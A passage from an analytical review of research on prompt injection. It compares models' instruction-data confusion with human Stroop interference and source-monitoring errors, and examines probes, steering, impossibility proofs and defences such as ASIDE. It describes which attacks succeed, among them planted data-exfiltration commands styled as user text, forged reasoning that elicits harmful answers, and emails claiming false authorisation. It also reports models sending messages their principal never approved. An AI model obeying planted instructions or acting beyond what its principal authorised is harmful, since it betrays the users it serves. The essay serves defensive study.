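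*CogBattery* provides comparable evidence from 54 models. If its Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks all measured a general ability to control responses, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. But scores on tasks from the same group were no more closely related than scores on tasks from different groups. The main factor the scores shared was closely related to model size. None of the 13 tasks includes an embedded instruction, although one tests whether a model can identify who provided a piece of information.

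To find out whether the two failures are correlated, researchers would need to measure both in the same models and control for model size. Otherwise, a correlation might only reflect that bigger models are better at most things. Size could also hide a real connection, because the largest models in *CogBattery* did well on the Stroop task, while larger Qwen3 models were worse at ignoring stray notes in a document. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions would also be useful, since the training that reduced interference in Wang's experiment could make models more likely to obey embedded requests.

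A Stroop item also contains no instruction to the model, so a Stroop score should reveal very little about attacks that work by imitating the user or claiming authority. It is more likely to be informative about innocent cases, in which a document happens to contain something the model has often responded to.

The results on long lists suggest a way to check this. A researcher could ask a model to translate a list of 40 questions and, separately, a list of 40 statements. If the failure resembles Stroop interference, the model should translate the first few questions and then start answering later ones instead, but it should translate all the statements.

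## Finding out how a model decides who is speaking

A model that obeys a sentence on a web page may have mistaken the sentence for a message from the user. People make a comparable mistake when they remember a claim but attribute it to the wrong person. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay gave the standard account of source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from, in 1993. They argued that memories don't come with labels naming their sources, so people infer the source from a memory's qualities, such as how clearly they recall a voice or a place, or how much effort they remember putting into an idea.

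This account predicts that people will confuse two speakers more often if the speakers are alike, and that they will sometimes mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one. It also predicts that people will make fewer of these errors when they check the source more carefully. In a 1989 experiment, Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then gave them a description that mentioned objects missing from the picture. When asked only whether an object had been in the picture, people often said yes to objects they had read about but not seen, but they largely avoided this mistake when asked where they had come across each object.

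A language model has less need than a person to infer who is speaking, because role tags stay in its input like the names in a play script. If it still mistakes one speaker for another as people do, the style of the text must be outweighing its tag.

### Probes that measure role

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, first released in March 2026, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell looked for this inside the models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the token in its context. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from these numbers, in this case the role.

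Real conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. User messages have user tags, but they also sound like user messages, so a probe could learn to recognise the style and never use the tag. The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text per model and placed each one inside five different kinds of tag: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its final answer. The wording was the same in all five versions, so only the effect of the tags could tell them apart. The probe never saw the hidden states of the tags themselves, only those of the text inside them. For a hidden state h, it calculates

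P(role | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b hold the weights the probe learned for each role, and softmax turns the five resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and name the other four the same way.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's private reasoning scored 85 percent on the reasoning role, while the user's messages scored 3 percent and the model's answers 5 percent. The probe had not been trained on conversations, so this was some evidence that it worked on them. But the reasoning still scored 83 percent when the researchers removed every tag. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it scored 85 percent, and its Userness was 2 percent.

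The researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open models, but put real users' text inside tool tags. If the tags determined the role, Userness should have dropped to about zero.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
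| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user" in the same way, and that style has more influence than the tag when the two conflict. They call this role confusion. It is similar to the human error, because in both cases text is attributed to the speaker it more closely resembles.

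However, a high Userness score shows only that style and tag overlap along the direction the probe reads, not that the model has lost the information in the tag. A hidden state reflects both the tag and the style, and each can raise the score for a role. The probe was trained on text whose style was the same for all five roles, so its training didn't require it to ignore style. Text in a strong user style can therefore produce a high Userness score even if the tag has left its usual trace in the hidden state, and later layers might still be able to use that trace. Whether the overlap matters depends on whether the score predicts what the model does.

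### Measured confusion and successful attacks

The attacks that worked best in these experiments made planted text resemble text from a more trusted source, either through its style or through a statement about where it came from. In the main experiment, gpt-oss-20b worked as an agent with access to software tools and had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send private data elsewhere. Ye and colleagues kept this command the same and varied only the text around it, using 212 different surroundings in 1,000 attempts. Some surroundings attributed the command to the user, others to the model or a tool, and 30 gave no sign of a source. The researchers measured the Userness of the command's own tokens before the model responded to the page.

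The share of attempts that succeeded rose almost steadily, from 2 percent in the band with the lowest Userness to 70 percent in the band with the highest. The content of the command never changed, so it can't explain the rise.

Another possibility is that some surroundings are more effective for other reasons and just happen to raise Userness. About a quarter of the surroundings attributed the command to the user, including all of the top 5 percent by Userness. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicts success from both Userness and the stated source. For the same stated source, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. But the stated source also mattered at the same level of Userness, so the probe picks up only part of its effect on the model. The odds were, by the regression's estimate, about 4.4 times as high when the surroundings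 attributed the command to the user as when they attributed it to a tool.

A second set of attacks imitated the model's private reasoning to get it to answer harmful requests. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9 percent among those that looked least like reasoning to 90 percent among those that looked most like it. The imitations scored 79 percent on the reasoning role, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68 percent. Rewording the imitations in ordinary language, with the same argument, lowered their score to 29 percent. Across the six models attacked, it reduced the average success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

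The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60 percent of the time, and plausible ones 63 percent. If the attacks had worked by persuasion, with the models correctly identifying the argument as an outsider's, plausible justifications should have succeeded much more often. The result is better explained by the models misidentifying the source, at least for this type of attack.

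### Whether role confusion is the cause

Ye and colleagues present role confusion as the reason prompt injection works. But they changed the role score only by changing the text, which also affects much else. A stricter test is to change the role signal inside the model while keeping the text the same. Researchers can do this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers to move the model's hidden states in a chosen direction.

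Mogford explored changes to the hidden states in a forum post of June 2026, and one reader asked for the code to see exactly what Mogford had run. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model to see whether they could help detect injections. The probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper treats this part as exploratory, and it measured how much planted text resembled a system message rather than a user message.

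*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft study, is the most informative follow-up. It applied the same kind of probe to two models and also steered them. The original finding held up on gpt-oss-20b, where successful attacks had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined. Steering that model along the role direction also changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success, and steering of comparable strength along the role direction had no effect.

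This is a serious problem for the general claim, because a Qwen3-30B model in the table above showed 75.7 percent Userness for user-style text under tool tags. A model can apparently show role confusion on the probe without that confusion determining which instructions it follows. Ye and colleagues related Userness to attack success only on gpt-oss-20b.

Even on gpt-oss-20b, the planted text usually didn't look like a user message. In 96 percent of Russinovich's samples, it looked more tool-like than the genuine record next to it. Successful attacks were user-like only in comparison with failed ones.

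Russinovich found a direction that worked more widely by comparing cases where a model followed an embedded instruction with cases where it resisted one. Subtracting this direction made models obey embedded instructions less. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 percent, while random directions of the same size never raised it in any model. This is good evidence that something inside these models controls whether they act on planted text. But the direction is derived from the models' behaviour, so it could equally represent a readiness to obey or a judgement about who is speaking. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the failure is closer to Stroop interference or to a source-monitoring error.

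The same study shows why prediction alone is weak evidence that a direction influences the model's decision. Another direction separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the success rate at about 30 percent, so that direction probably reflected the decision without influencing it.

Some attacks don't seem to depend on how the model represents the planted text. When an attack changed only a detail of an action the user had requested, probes on the planted text predicted success at roughly chance level (0.53). Success became predictable only as the model wrote out the altered detail (0.82 to 0.90). By then, the model had typically quoted the planted sentence in its own reasoning and adopted it. People can similarly repeat another person's idea and later mistake it for their own, although nobody has shown that the model misattributes the sentence in this way.

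*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* shows that four models are bad at distinguishing their privileged text from untrusted input by one measure, and the evidence that this makes them obey the untrusted input is good for only one of the four. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, drew a stronger conclusion than these results allow. He took the paper to confirm that models can't distinguish the two kinds of text.

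### Instructions and data under the same tag

Role tags don't help with the question to be translated in the opening example, because the user's request and the question are in the same message. High Userness would be correct for both. The outcome there depends on whether the model represents the question as text to translate.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied this distinction in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They put the same command in a user message either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. In the hardest test, they reversed the relationship between quotation marks and role, so that a probe relying on the punctuation would fail. The probes still scored 0.92 on both models, meaning they ranked a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data 92 percent of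 the time. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

These models evidently represent whether they should carry out a command or summarise it. But the probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where it may have detected the task itself instead of the status of the command. Information about the task would still help a model that has to translate a question.

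Yu and colleagues then asked where in the Qwen network this signal affects behaviour. They took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied the part of the hidden state that lies along the role direction from one to the other:

h′ = h + d(d · (h_other − h))

Here d is the role direction, with a length of 1, and d · (h_other − h) measures how far apart the two hidden states are along it. Copying only the component along d at layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, even though the probes could already detect the role there. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98 percent of cases, while copying everything except that component changed it in only 4 to 7 percent.

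The large effect in the later layers is puzzling because both prompts were direct requests from a user. If the direction carried only role, the two hidden states should barely have differed along it, and copying should have had almost no effect. By those layers, the direction must also carry information about which action to take. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate role.

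Other tests link the signal more directly to the failure. In a separate set of controlled attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, steering against the role direction reduced attack success from 46 to 26 percent without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. But directions that worked for one source of outside text transferred poorly to others, which suggests that the model does not use a single internal representation of "this is only data" for all of them.

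### Rank and position

Models also have to rank the instructions that are meant for them. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks with two contradictory requirements, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. One requirement was in the system message, which should take priority, and the other was in the user message. They used 100 tasks and six pairs of requirements, and each requirement had priority in half of the cases.

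When given a single requirement, the models met it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When two requirements conflicted, the worst model, a small Qwen, followed the one in the system message in only 9.6 percent of cases on average, and the best, GPT-4o-mini, in 45.8 percent. Telling the models explicitly that they must always follow the system requirement helped somewhat, but the best result, from GPT-4o on short prompts, was still only 63.8 percent. All six models are from the GPT-4o generation, so these rates don't show how current models behave.

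The models also strongly preferred certain requirements, regardless of which one had priority. This looks more like a habit competing with the task than a mistake about who is speaking. Presenting a requirement as coming from an authority or an expert, or as the view of a majority, influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb such social hierarchies from their pretraining text.

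The user's requirement had two possible advantages in this design, since it came later and was next to the task. Repeating the task in the system message should have reduced the second advantage, but on short prompts five of the six models then followed the system requirement even less often. The order never changed, so its effect wasn't tested. The results also can't show whether the models failed to recognise the system message or recognised it and disregarded it.

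Ye and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system message, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the beginning scored nearly 100 percent on the system role, and the score fell steadily from there. The real system message scored about 5 percent, much like the untagged text just before it. The probe's training text appeared at the same positions in every role, so the probe could not have learned to rely on position. The model itself must therefore associate the system role with the start of the input.

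A model could reasonably learn this, since system messages nearly always come first. In normal use, tag and position agree, as the word and ink color do on a congruent trial, so a model can do well by following either. Further training can strengthen such a shortcut. An attacker who controls only a web page usually can't move text to the start of the input, so the more direct risk is to developers, whose instructions may lose priority when they appear late in a long system message. Ye and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b here and warn that models differ a lot in how they learn to treat system messages.

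Position also complicates the test for goal neglect suggested earlier, which was to add irrelevant rules and see whether the model breaks the relevant one more often. If the extra rules come first, the relevant rule is further from the start, and the model may give it less weight for that reason alone. An experimenter should therefore put the extra rules after the relevant one.

### Naming a source and acting on it

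Models do well when explicitly asked who said what. In one of the 13 tasks in *CogBattery*, they read stories containing quotations and identify who provided a piece of information. Across three styles of quotation, the 54 models were more accurate on average than the roughly 100 people in the original study. Both groups did worse with direct speech than with indirect speech, by 7.8 percentage points for people and 2.7 for models, but the difference between these gaps is not reliable.

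The comparison favours the models, because the stories stayed in their input while people had to remember them. There were also only three stories. We can therefore conclude little about memory, but the result does show that models can usually find an attribution in a text when asked to. These attributions were part of the story, whereas a role tag is a marker around the text, so a model could be good at using attributions but still bad at using role tags.

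When a model reads an embedded instruction, nobody asks it where the sentence came from. People in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment could often identify the source of an object when asked, but failed to use that knowledge when the question was about something else. Identifying a source and using that knowledge to decide what to do may be separate abilities in models too. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, models rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted, and even when they did, they often followed the lower-priority instruction.

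By contrast, in one successful attack that Ye and colleagues print, the model's reasoning attributes the planted command to the user, so the model both misidentified the command's source and obeyed it. But the planted text also attributed the command to the user, and the model may just have repeated that.

A direct test would use the same embedded instructions in three separate conversations. In the first, the model only does its task, and researchers record whether it obeys the instructions. In the second, it only says who wrote them. If it obeys in the first and names the user in the second, it probably has the source wrong. If it obeys but correctly names the web page, it could identify the source but didn't act on that information, although the question itself may have prompted a more careful check than the model made during the task. The third conversation helps with this problem by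 asking for the source first and then giving the task. If the model obeys less often there than in the first, it can identify the source but doesn't normally use it, and a routine check before acting might prevent some of the failures. If it names the page correctly and obeys just as often, asking about the source doesn't prevent the failures.

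## Testing whether general-purpose instruction following is the cause

A system that accepts any task in ordinary language has to let language change what it does. The strongest form of the claim about generality is that some document will therefore always be able to take control of the system, however carefully anyone builds or trains it. If so, people who take instructions would have the same weakness.

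The claim that general-purpose instruction following causes instruction-data confusion has three versions. The strongest is that the confusion is logically necessary, so no design could avoid it. A more moderate version is that a system could keep instructions and data apart, but only by giving up the shared representations that let it learn so many tasks. The weakest is that the confusion comes from current training, which rewards models for answering requests and seldom teaches them not to act on one.

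A single general-purpose system that never confused instructions with data would show that the confusion is not logically necessary. If shared processing causes the confusion, separating instructions from data should have a drawback, such as slower learning or fewer skills. But if the cause is training, a model should be able to get much better at telling them apart and still perform its full range of tasks.

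### Is it logically necessary?

One informal argument draws on Gödel and Turing to claim that general-purpose instruction following makes prompt injection unavoidable. The blog post *Is Prompt Injection an Unsolvable Problem in AI?* retells a story from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a tortoise makes records that shake apart the phonograph playing them. A phonograph that can reproduce every sound can also reproduce the sound that breaks it. Similarly, according to the post, a system that can follow any instruction can follow the instruction to ignore its others.

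The analogy to Turing's halting proof doesn't hold. The proof assumes a program that correctly predicts whether any other program will halt, then constructs a program that does the opposite of the prediction. This produces a contradiction because the correct answer depends on the prediction. But the correct French translation of "stop following your other instructions" is the same whatever the translator does. A general system must be able to follow any words it receives as an instruction, but it doesn't have to follow the same words when they appear in a document.

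Everyday examples also count against general-purpose instruction following as the cause. A database can still carry out any command in its language when developers send visitors' text separately from the commands. An office temp could take instructions only by phone, treat everything in the post as material to process, and still do any office task the caller described.

This arrangement fails if the caller says "do whatever the letter asks". The temp then has to follow the letter or disobey the caller, so a fully general system must sometimes let a document direct it. Even then, the letter has this power only because the caller gave it. The temp's decision is harder if the caller says "do what the letter asks if the department head has approved it", and the letter contains a claim that she has.

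Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, base a proof on cases like this. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should pay. If an attacker made it up, the agent shouldn't. An agent that can't check has exactly the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability p in both:

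P(pay when forged) + P(withhold when genuine) = p + (1 − p) = 1

For example, an agent that pays 30 percent of such requests will pay 30 of every 100 forged ones and refuse 70 of every 100 genuine ones. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the agent lacks the information to tell them apart.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only where such indistinguishable cases exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that it doesn't prove they exist in every application, and that a reliable check would remove them. The theorem also doesn't predict how many errors an agent will make. If one request in 1,000 is forged, an agent that pays every request is wrong 0.1% of the time.

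Nothing in the proof is specific to language models, so it should apply equally to a clerk who can't reach the department head. It doesn't depend on the system being general-purpose, since a program that only processed refunds would face the same choice. The proof doesn't cover a model that answers a question it was asked to translate, because translating is right in that case whatever the hidden facts are. The limit that people and models share applies to acting on claims that nobody can verify.

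Many of the failures in the same paper have a simpler explanation. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, where only one version claimed that the assistant already had authorisation to reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0 percent of the emails with the false claim and 49.8 percent of those without it, so the claim added only about 4 points. A version of the model with SecAlign's injection training did worse, replying to 88.2 and 85.1 percent respectively. The emails without the claim contained no forged approval to detect, and the user's request for a summary should have been enough to keep the model from replying.

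### Impossibility proofs about the network

Other proofs start from the design of language models. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that it is impossible to prevent prompt injection perfectly in a standard model. They define security as "semantic-faithful control", which means that a model's important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, depend on what an untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it. Rewording the text or adding meaningless characters must not change the decision.

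The proof has three premises:

1. Untrusted text reaches the part of the computation that makes these decisions.
2. The model has to infer where a text came from using internal representations that trusted and untrusted text share.
3. There are endlessly many ways to encode the same meaning, and the model has trained on only finitely many.

The first premise is true of any ordinary model, which otherwise couldn't use a document to decide anything. For the second, Pant and colleagues use a standard formula for the lowest possible error rate when a judge has to tell two equally common sources apart:

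error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. If TV is 0.9, even an ideal judge is wrong 5 percent of the time.

At the input, the representations of single instruction and data tokens certainly overlap, because a word like "write" has the same starting representation in both. Later layers add context, including the role tags, and Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the overlap persists there. They measured how much the two kinds of text differ inside Llama 3.1 8B, but their measure can be well below its maximum even when two distributions don't overlap. The experiments in *ASIDE* are evidence against overlap in later layers, because a simple classifier could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers, even in ordinary models.

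The third premise is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Pant and colleagues draw. Finite training can't guarantee how a model will treat an encoding it has never seen. The last step of the proof concludes from this that the model will get some encoding wrong, which doesn't follow. A model that had learned to refuse everything and never use a tool would be useless, but it would be a counterexample because its decisions would never vary with the encoding.

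People also learn from finitely many examples, so the weaker conclusion applies to them too. It applies to nearly everything anyone learns, including addition, which makes it a poor explanation of this particular failure.

The definition of security doesn't fit the failure very well either. A model that sent an email whenever a document contained a request for one, however it was worded, would satisfy the definition. The experiments don't demonstrate the failure directly. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model, and both models refused every time. The attacks did change the length and tone of the replies, but the researchers accept that this isn't strictly a violation.

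*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper, which rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. For example, if prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and those below 0.6 are safe, the wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.6 unchanged. Because its rewrites can't change abruptly, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.6 unchanged, and it can move prompts just above 0.6 only slightly. If harm rises steeply enough there, some of those prompts remain unsafe after rewriting.

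The result depends heavily on ruling out sudden jumps. A filter that rejects suspicious prompts makes such a jump, and *The Defense Trilemma* excludes systems that may reject or redirect prompts. The result also wouldn't cover a secretary who returns a suspicious letter unread. Like the proof by Pant and colleagues, the argument doesn't depend on how many tasks the model can do. So even if both results held without qualification, they wouldn't show that generality causes instruction-data confusion.

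### The cost of shared representations

The version based on shared representations comes from research on why people find it hard to do two things at once. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen (who also worked on the 1990 model of the Stroop task) and their colleagues study networks that learn several tasks. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of organising a network's hidden (intermediate) units.

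The smallest useful case has two inputs and two outputs. Suppose a network receives a word and its colour, and can respond by speaking or by pressing a key. This gives four tasks: say the colour, press the key for the colour, say the word, and press the key for the word.

With shared representations, the network has one set of hidden units for colour and one for the word, and each set connects to both outputs. With separate representations, each of the four tasks has its own set, which connects only to the output that task uses.

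Sharing reduces the number of examples a network needs. As an invented example, suppose it takes 100 examples to learn to recognise an input and 20 more to connect it to a response. The shared network learns to recognise each of the two inputs once, then learns four connections, so it needs 2 × 100 + 4 × 20 = 280 examples. The separate network learns all four tasks from scratch, so it needs 4 × 120 = 480. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the totals would be 3,000 and 12,000.

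The drawback appears when the network does two tasks at once. Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink, and the network has to name the ink colour and press the key for the word. These tasks use different inputs and different outputs, so they don't have to conflict.

| Output | Correct response | Signals with shared units | Signals with separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | "Red" | Red and green | Red |
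| Key | Green | Green and red | Green |

In the shared network, the colour units also send "red" to the key and the word units also send "green" to the voice, so starting the two requested tasks triggers the other two. Separate units prevent this, but the network then has to learn the tasks one by one. The shared network can also avoid the problem by doing one task at a time.

The crosstalk in this example follows from the wiring. The learning advantage comes from earlier experiments by Musslick and colleagues, which found that networks learned a set of tasks faster with shared representations. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) simulated multitasking in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*. They trained a network with 100 hidden units until it made almost no errors on individual tasks, then switched on several task units at once. But they had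 fixed some connections so that tasks with the same input would share representations. The simulation can therefore show what sharing does, but not how much of it a network would develop on its own.

Applying the multitasking results to embedded instructions requires a further inference. A language model presumably understands a question in much the same way whether it's going to translate the question or answer it. This is efficient, and it may mean that much of what the model needs for an answer is already active while it translates. In the worked example, however, interference starts only when someone switches on two tasks, and a user who asks for a translation has switched on one. The question itself would have to switch on the second task for interference to explain why a model answers it instead of translating it. The networks in the example, like the 1990 Stroop model, have no way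 to represent an input that switches on a task.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an experiment that comes closer to multitasking. In 100 email threads, a colleague asked an assistant both to take an internal action that the assistant's principal had authorised and to send an outsider a message that the principal had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the principal added that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

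Permission for one request seems to have carried over to the other, which looks like crosstalk. But without the extra sentence, a model might have assumed that the principal wouldn't mind. All three models are general-purpose, yet their failure rates differed by a factor of about ten. So even if sharing contributes to this failure, some general-purpose models can fail much less often than others.

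The theory should also apply to people, since their difficulty with multitasking prompted it. Human translators presumably use the same knowledge of a language to translate a question as to answer it, yet they rarely answer by mistake. Sharing knowledge between two tasks therefore can't be enough on its own to make someone confuse them.

### Models that learn only one task

A more direct test is to remove general-purpose instruction following and see whether the failure goes away. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) did this in *Jatmo* with davinci-002, an OpenAI model without instruction tuning. For each of seven tasks, such as translating from English to French or summarising reviews, they collected up to 400 inputs, had GPT-3.5 produce the outputs, and trained a copy of davinci-002 on these pairs. Each finished model receives only the data, with no instruction, and performs the one task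 it was trained on.

The single-task models' output quality was within 2 percent of GPT-3.5's. The researchers then planted instructions in the input text to print a single word. The best attacks succeeded on average 87 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and less than 0.5 percent against the single-task models. In the translation task, an instruction at the end of the text always worked on GPT-3.5 and never on the single-task model.

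Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the approach with newer models and more varied attacks. They trained three base models to summarise sets of three product reviews, and gave GPT-3.5 the same training for comparison. They tested each model on 72 attacks containing an instruction to add a word to its summary and 72 containing a request for the date.

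| Model | Overlap with reference summaries | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 100% |

The three single-task models were far from immune this time. The attacks were stronger, but the scoring also differed. Piet and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output contained nothing except the planted word, whereas Suri and McCrae also accepted the word at the end of an otherwise normal summary. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn to follow instructions to some extent from the how-to pages and programming forums in their pretraining text. If so, instruction tuning strengthens an existing tendency.

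GPT-3.5, the most informative case in the table, had the same narrow training as the other models, but every attack on it still succeeded. This suggests that training on one task doesn't undo earlier instruction tuning, much as people in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter search kept their old habit after the rule changed. But GPT-3.5 is much larger than the other models and quite different from them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

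Suri and McCrae also conclude that better models are easier to distract, because attack success rises with the quality of the summaries. The evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so its own summaries would naturally resemble them most. The decline among larger Qwen3 models on DistractionIF fits this conclusion, but the results for Claude models don't.

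Neither study shows that generality is the cause, because the single-task models differ from general ones in several ways at once. They can do fewer tasks, have had no instruction tuning and never receive an instruction in their input. A model that has never learned to take instructions from text resists injected instructions because it can't follow any.

A better experiment would train copies of one base model on two, 20, 200 and 2,000 tasks, with the same total number of examples and the instruction always in the input. The embedded instructions would have to come from tasks that every copy had learned, because a model can't carry out a task it hasn't learned. The two-task copy would only translate and answer questions. If it answered questions it was supposed to translate, a wide range of tasks couldn't be the cause. If such errors became steadily more frequent as the number of tasks increased,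 the case for generality would be much stronger.

### Marking data inside the network

Another test keeps general-purpose instruction following but changes how the network represents its input. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Tong Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a learned list of numbers to each token's representation, with a different list for each role. *ASIDE* instead rotates the representation of every data token by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and changing each pair (a, b) to (−b, a). The rotation adds no learned parameters and preserves the distances between data tokens. The surrounding software marks which text is data, so nothing an attacker types can prevent the rotation.

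The researchers trained base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They compared both methods with an ordinary design that had special markers around the data and a prompt that identified the instructions and the data. The table shows SEP scores for four of the six models.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, segment embedding | Separation, *ASIDE* | Utility, ordinary | Utility, *ASIDE* |
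|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Rotation raised separation in all six models, by 12 to 44 points. Utility didn't fall in the four models shown, but it fell from 70.3 to 63.0 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0 to 25.3 percent in Mistral 7B. On a separate test of general answer quality, Llama 3.1's score fell by less than 3 points and Mistral's rose slightly, so the utility scores may overstate the loss of ability.

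Segment embedding gave no consistent benefit, although these figures come from the group that developed rotation, a rival method. Both methods made instructions and data perfectly distinguishable at the first layer. This advantage lasted into the later layers with rotation but had mostly disappeared by then with segment embedding.

*ASIDE* also tested whether the rotation itself was responsible by giving the embedded instructions their unrotated form in a trained model. The model then obeyed almost twice as many of them. This is better causal evidence than most experiments on role tags provide, because only the marking of the words changed.

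The models had the same range of tasks and the same training data with and without rotation, so generality alone can't determine how often they fail. Sharing one network across tasks doesn't seem to be the whole problem either, because the rotated models still did this, and carrying a label through the network helped them considerably. They didn't need separate units for each task, and they usually lost little ability.

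Still, the *ASIDE* models in the table obeyed between 19 and 36 percent of the embedded instructions they were able to follow, even though their input marked exactly which text was data. Pant and colleagues exempt *ASIDE* from their impossibility proof because it provides the separation they call for, but these results show that an exempt model can still be insecure. On one set of planted attacks, rotation reduced the success rate from 47.0 to 8.1 percent for Qwen3 8B but only from 43.3 to 41.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

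All these tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange. The method also requires software to separate the data from the instructions beforehand. An email program can do this, but a chat assistant often can't, and a language model used to separate them could itself mistake data for instructions.

### Permanent limit or training problem

Security writer Bruce Schneier's influential essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the problem as one of design. In the 1960s, people could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, because the phone network sent its control signals along the same path as voices. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until a new system in the 1980s sent the signals separately. Schneier argues that nobody can separate control from data this way in a language model, because the model is useful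 when its input changes its behaviour.

Yet the essay ends by predicting that some researcher will eventually separate the two paths. Schneier therefore seems to regard the weakness as a property of current systems, even though parts of the argument make it sound logically necessary. The phone network also supports this reading, because separating its signals didn't make it less general. It could still connect any call.

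A December 2025 article by David C of the National Cyber Security Centre is more pessimistic. It describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into misusing them by someone who lacks them. Developers can normally fix this, but David C argues that in a language model they can only reduce the risk, even if they train the model to prioritise instructions or mark which text is data.

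The practical advice is to limit what the model can do after it reads untrusted text. Under one such rule, a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges, so a model reading a stranger's email can't use tools that the stranger isn't allowed to use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a strict rule of this kind works for a limited class of injections, whatever the model does. Such a rule protects the system around the model, but the model may be as confused as before. It also makes the assistant less general, because after reading the email it can no longer do everything its user might ask.

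Other researchers treat the failure mainly as something that better training can reduce. *StruQ* separates the developer's prompt and the user's data into two channels and trains a base model to follow instructions in that format. Unlike the single-task models, the resulting model still follows instructions. A small example in pnote.eu's *Prompt injection is not about segmentation* suggests why training might be the right target. A model was asked to check the grammar of a message that included a request for a joke about pirates, and it told the joke. When asked separately which part of the input was the real instruction, it answered correctly. The post concludes that the difficulty is getting the model to act on this distinction, which is also a plausible reading of the *ASIDE* results.

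The evidence favours this view as an explanation of failure rates, because changes to training or marking, including Penman's defence, have produced large differences in how often general-purpose models fail. It's less clear that training can eliminate the failures. An adaptive attacker nearly always got past SecAlign's later training, and none of these studies reports a general-purpose system that withstands such attackers while still following its full range of instructions.

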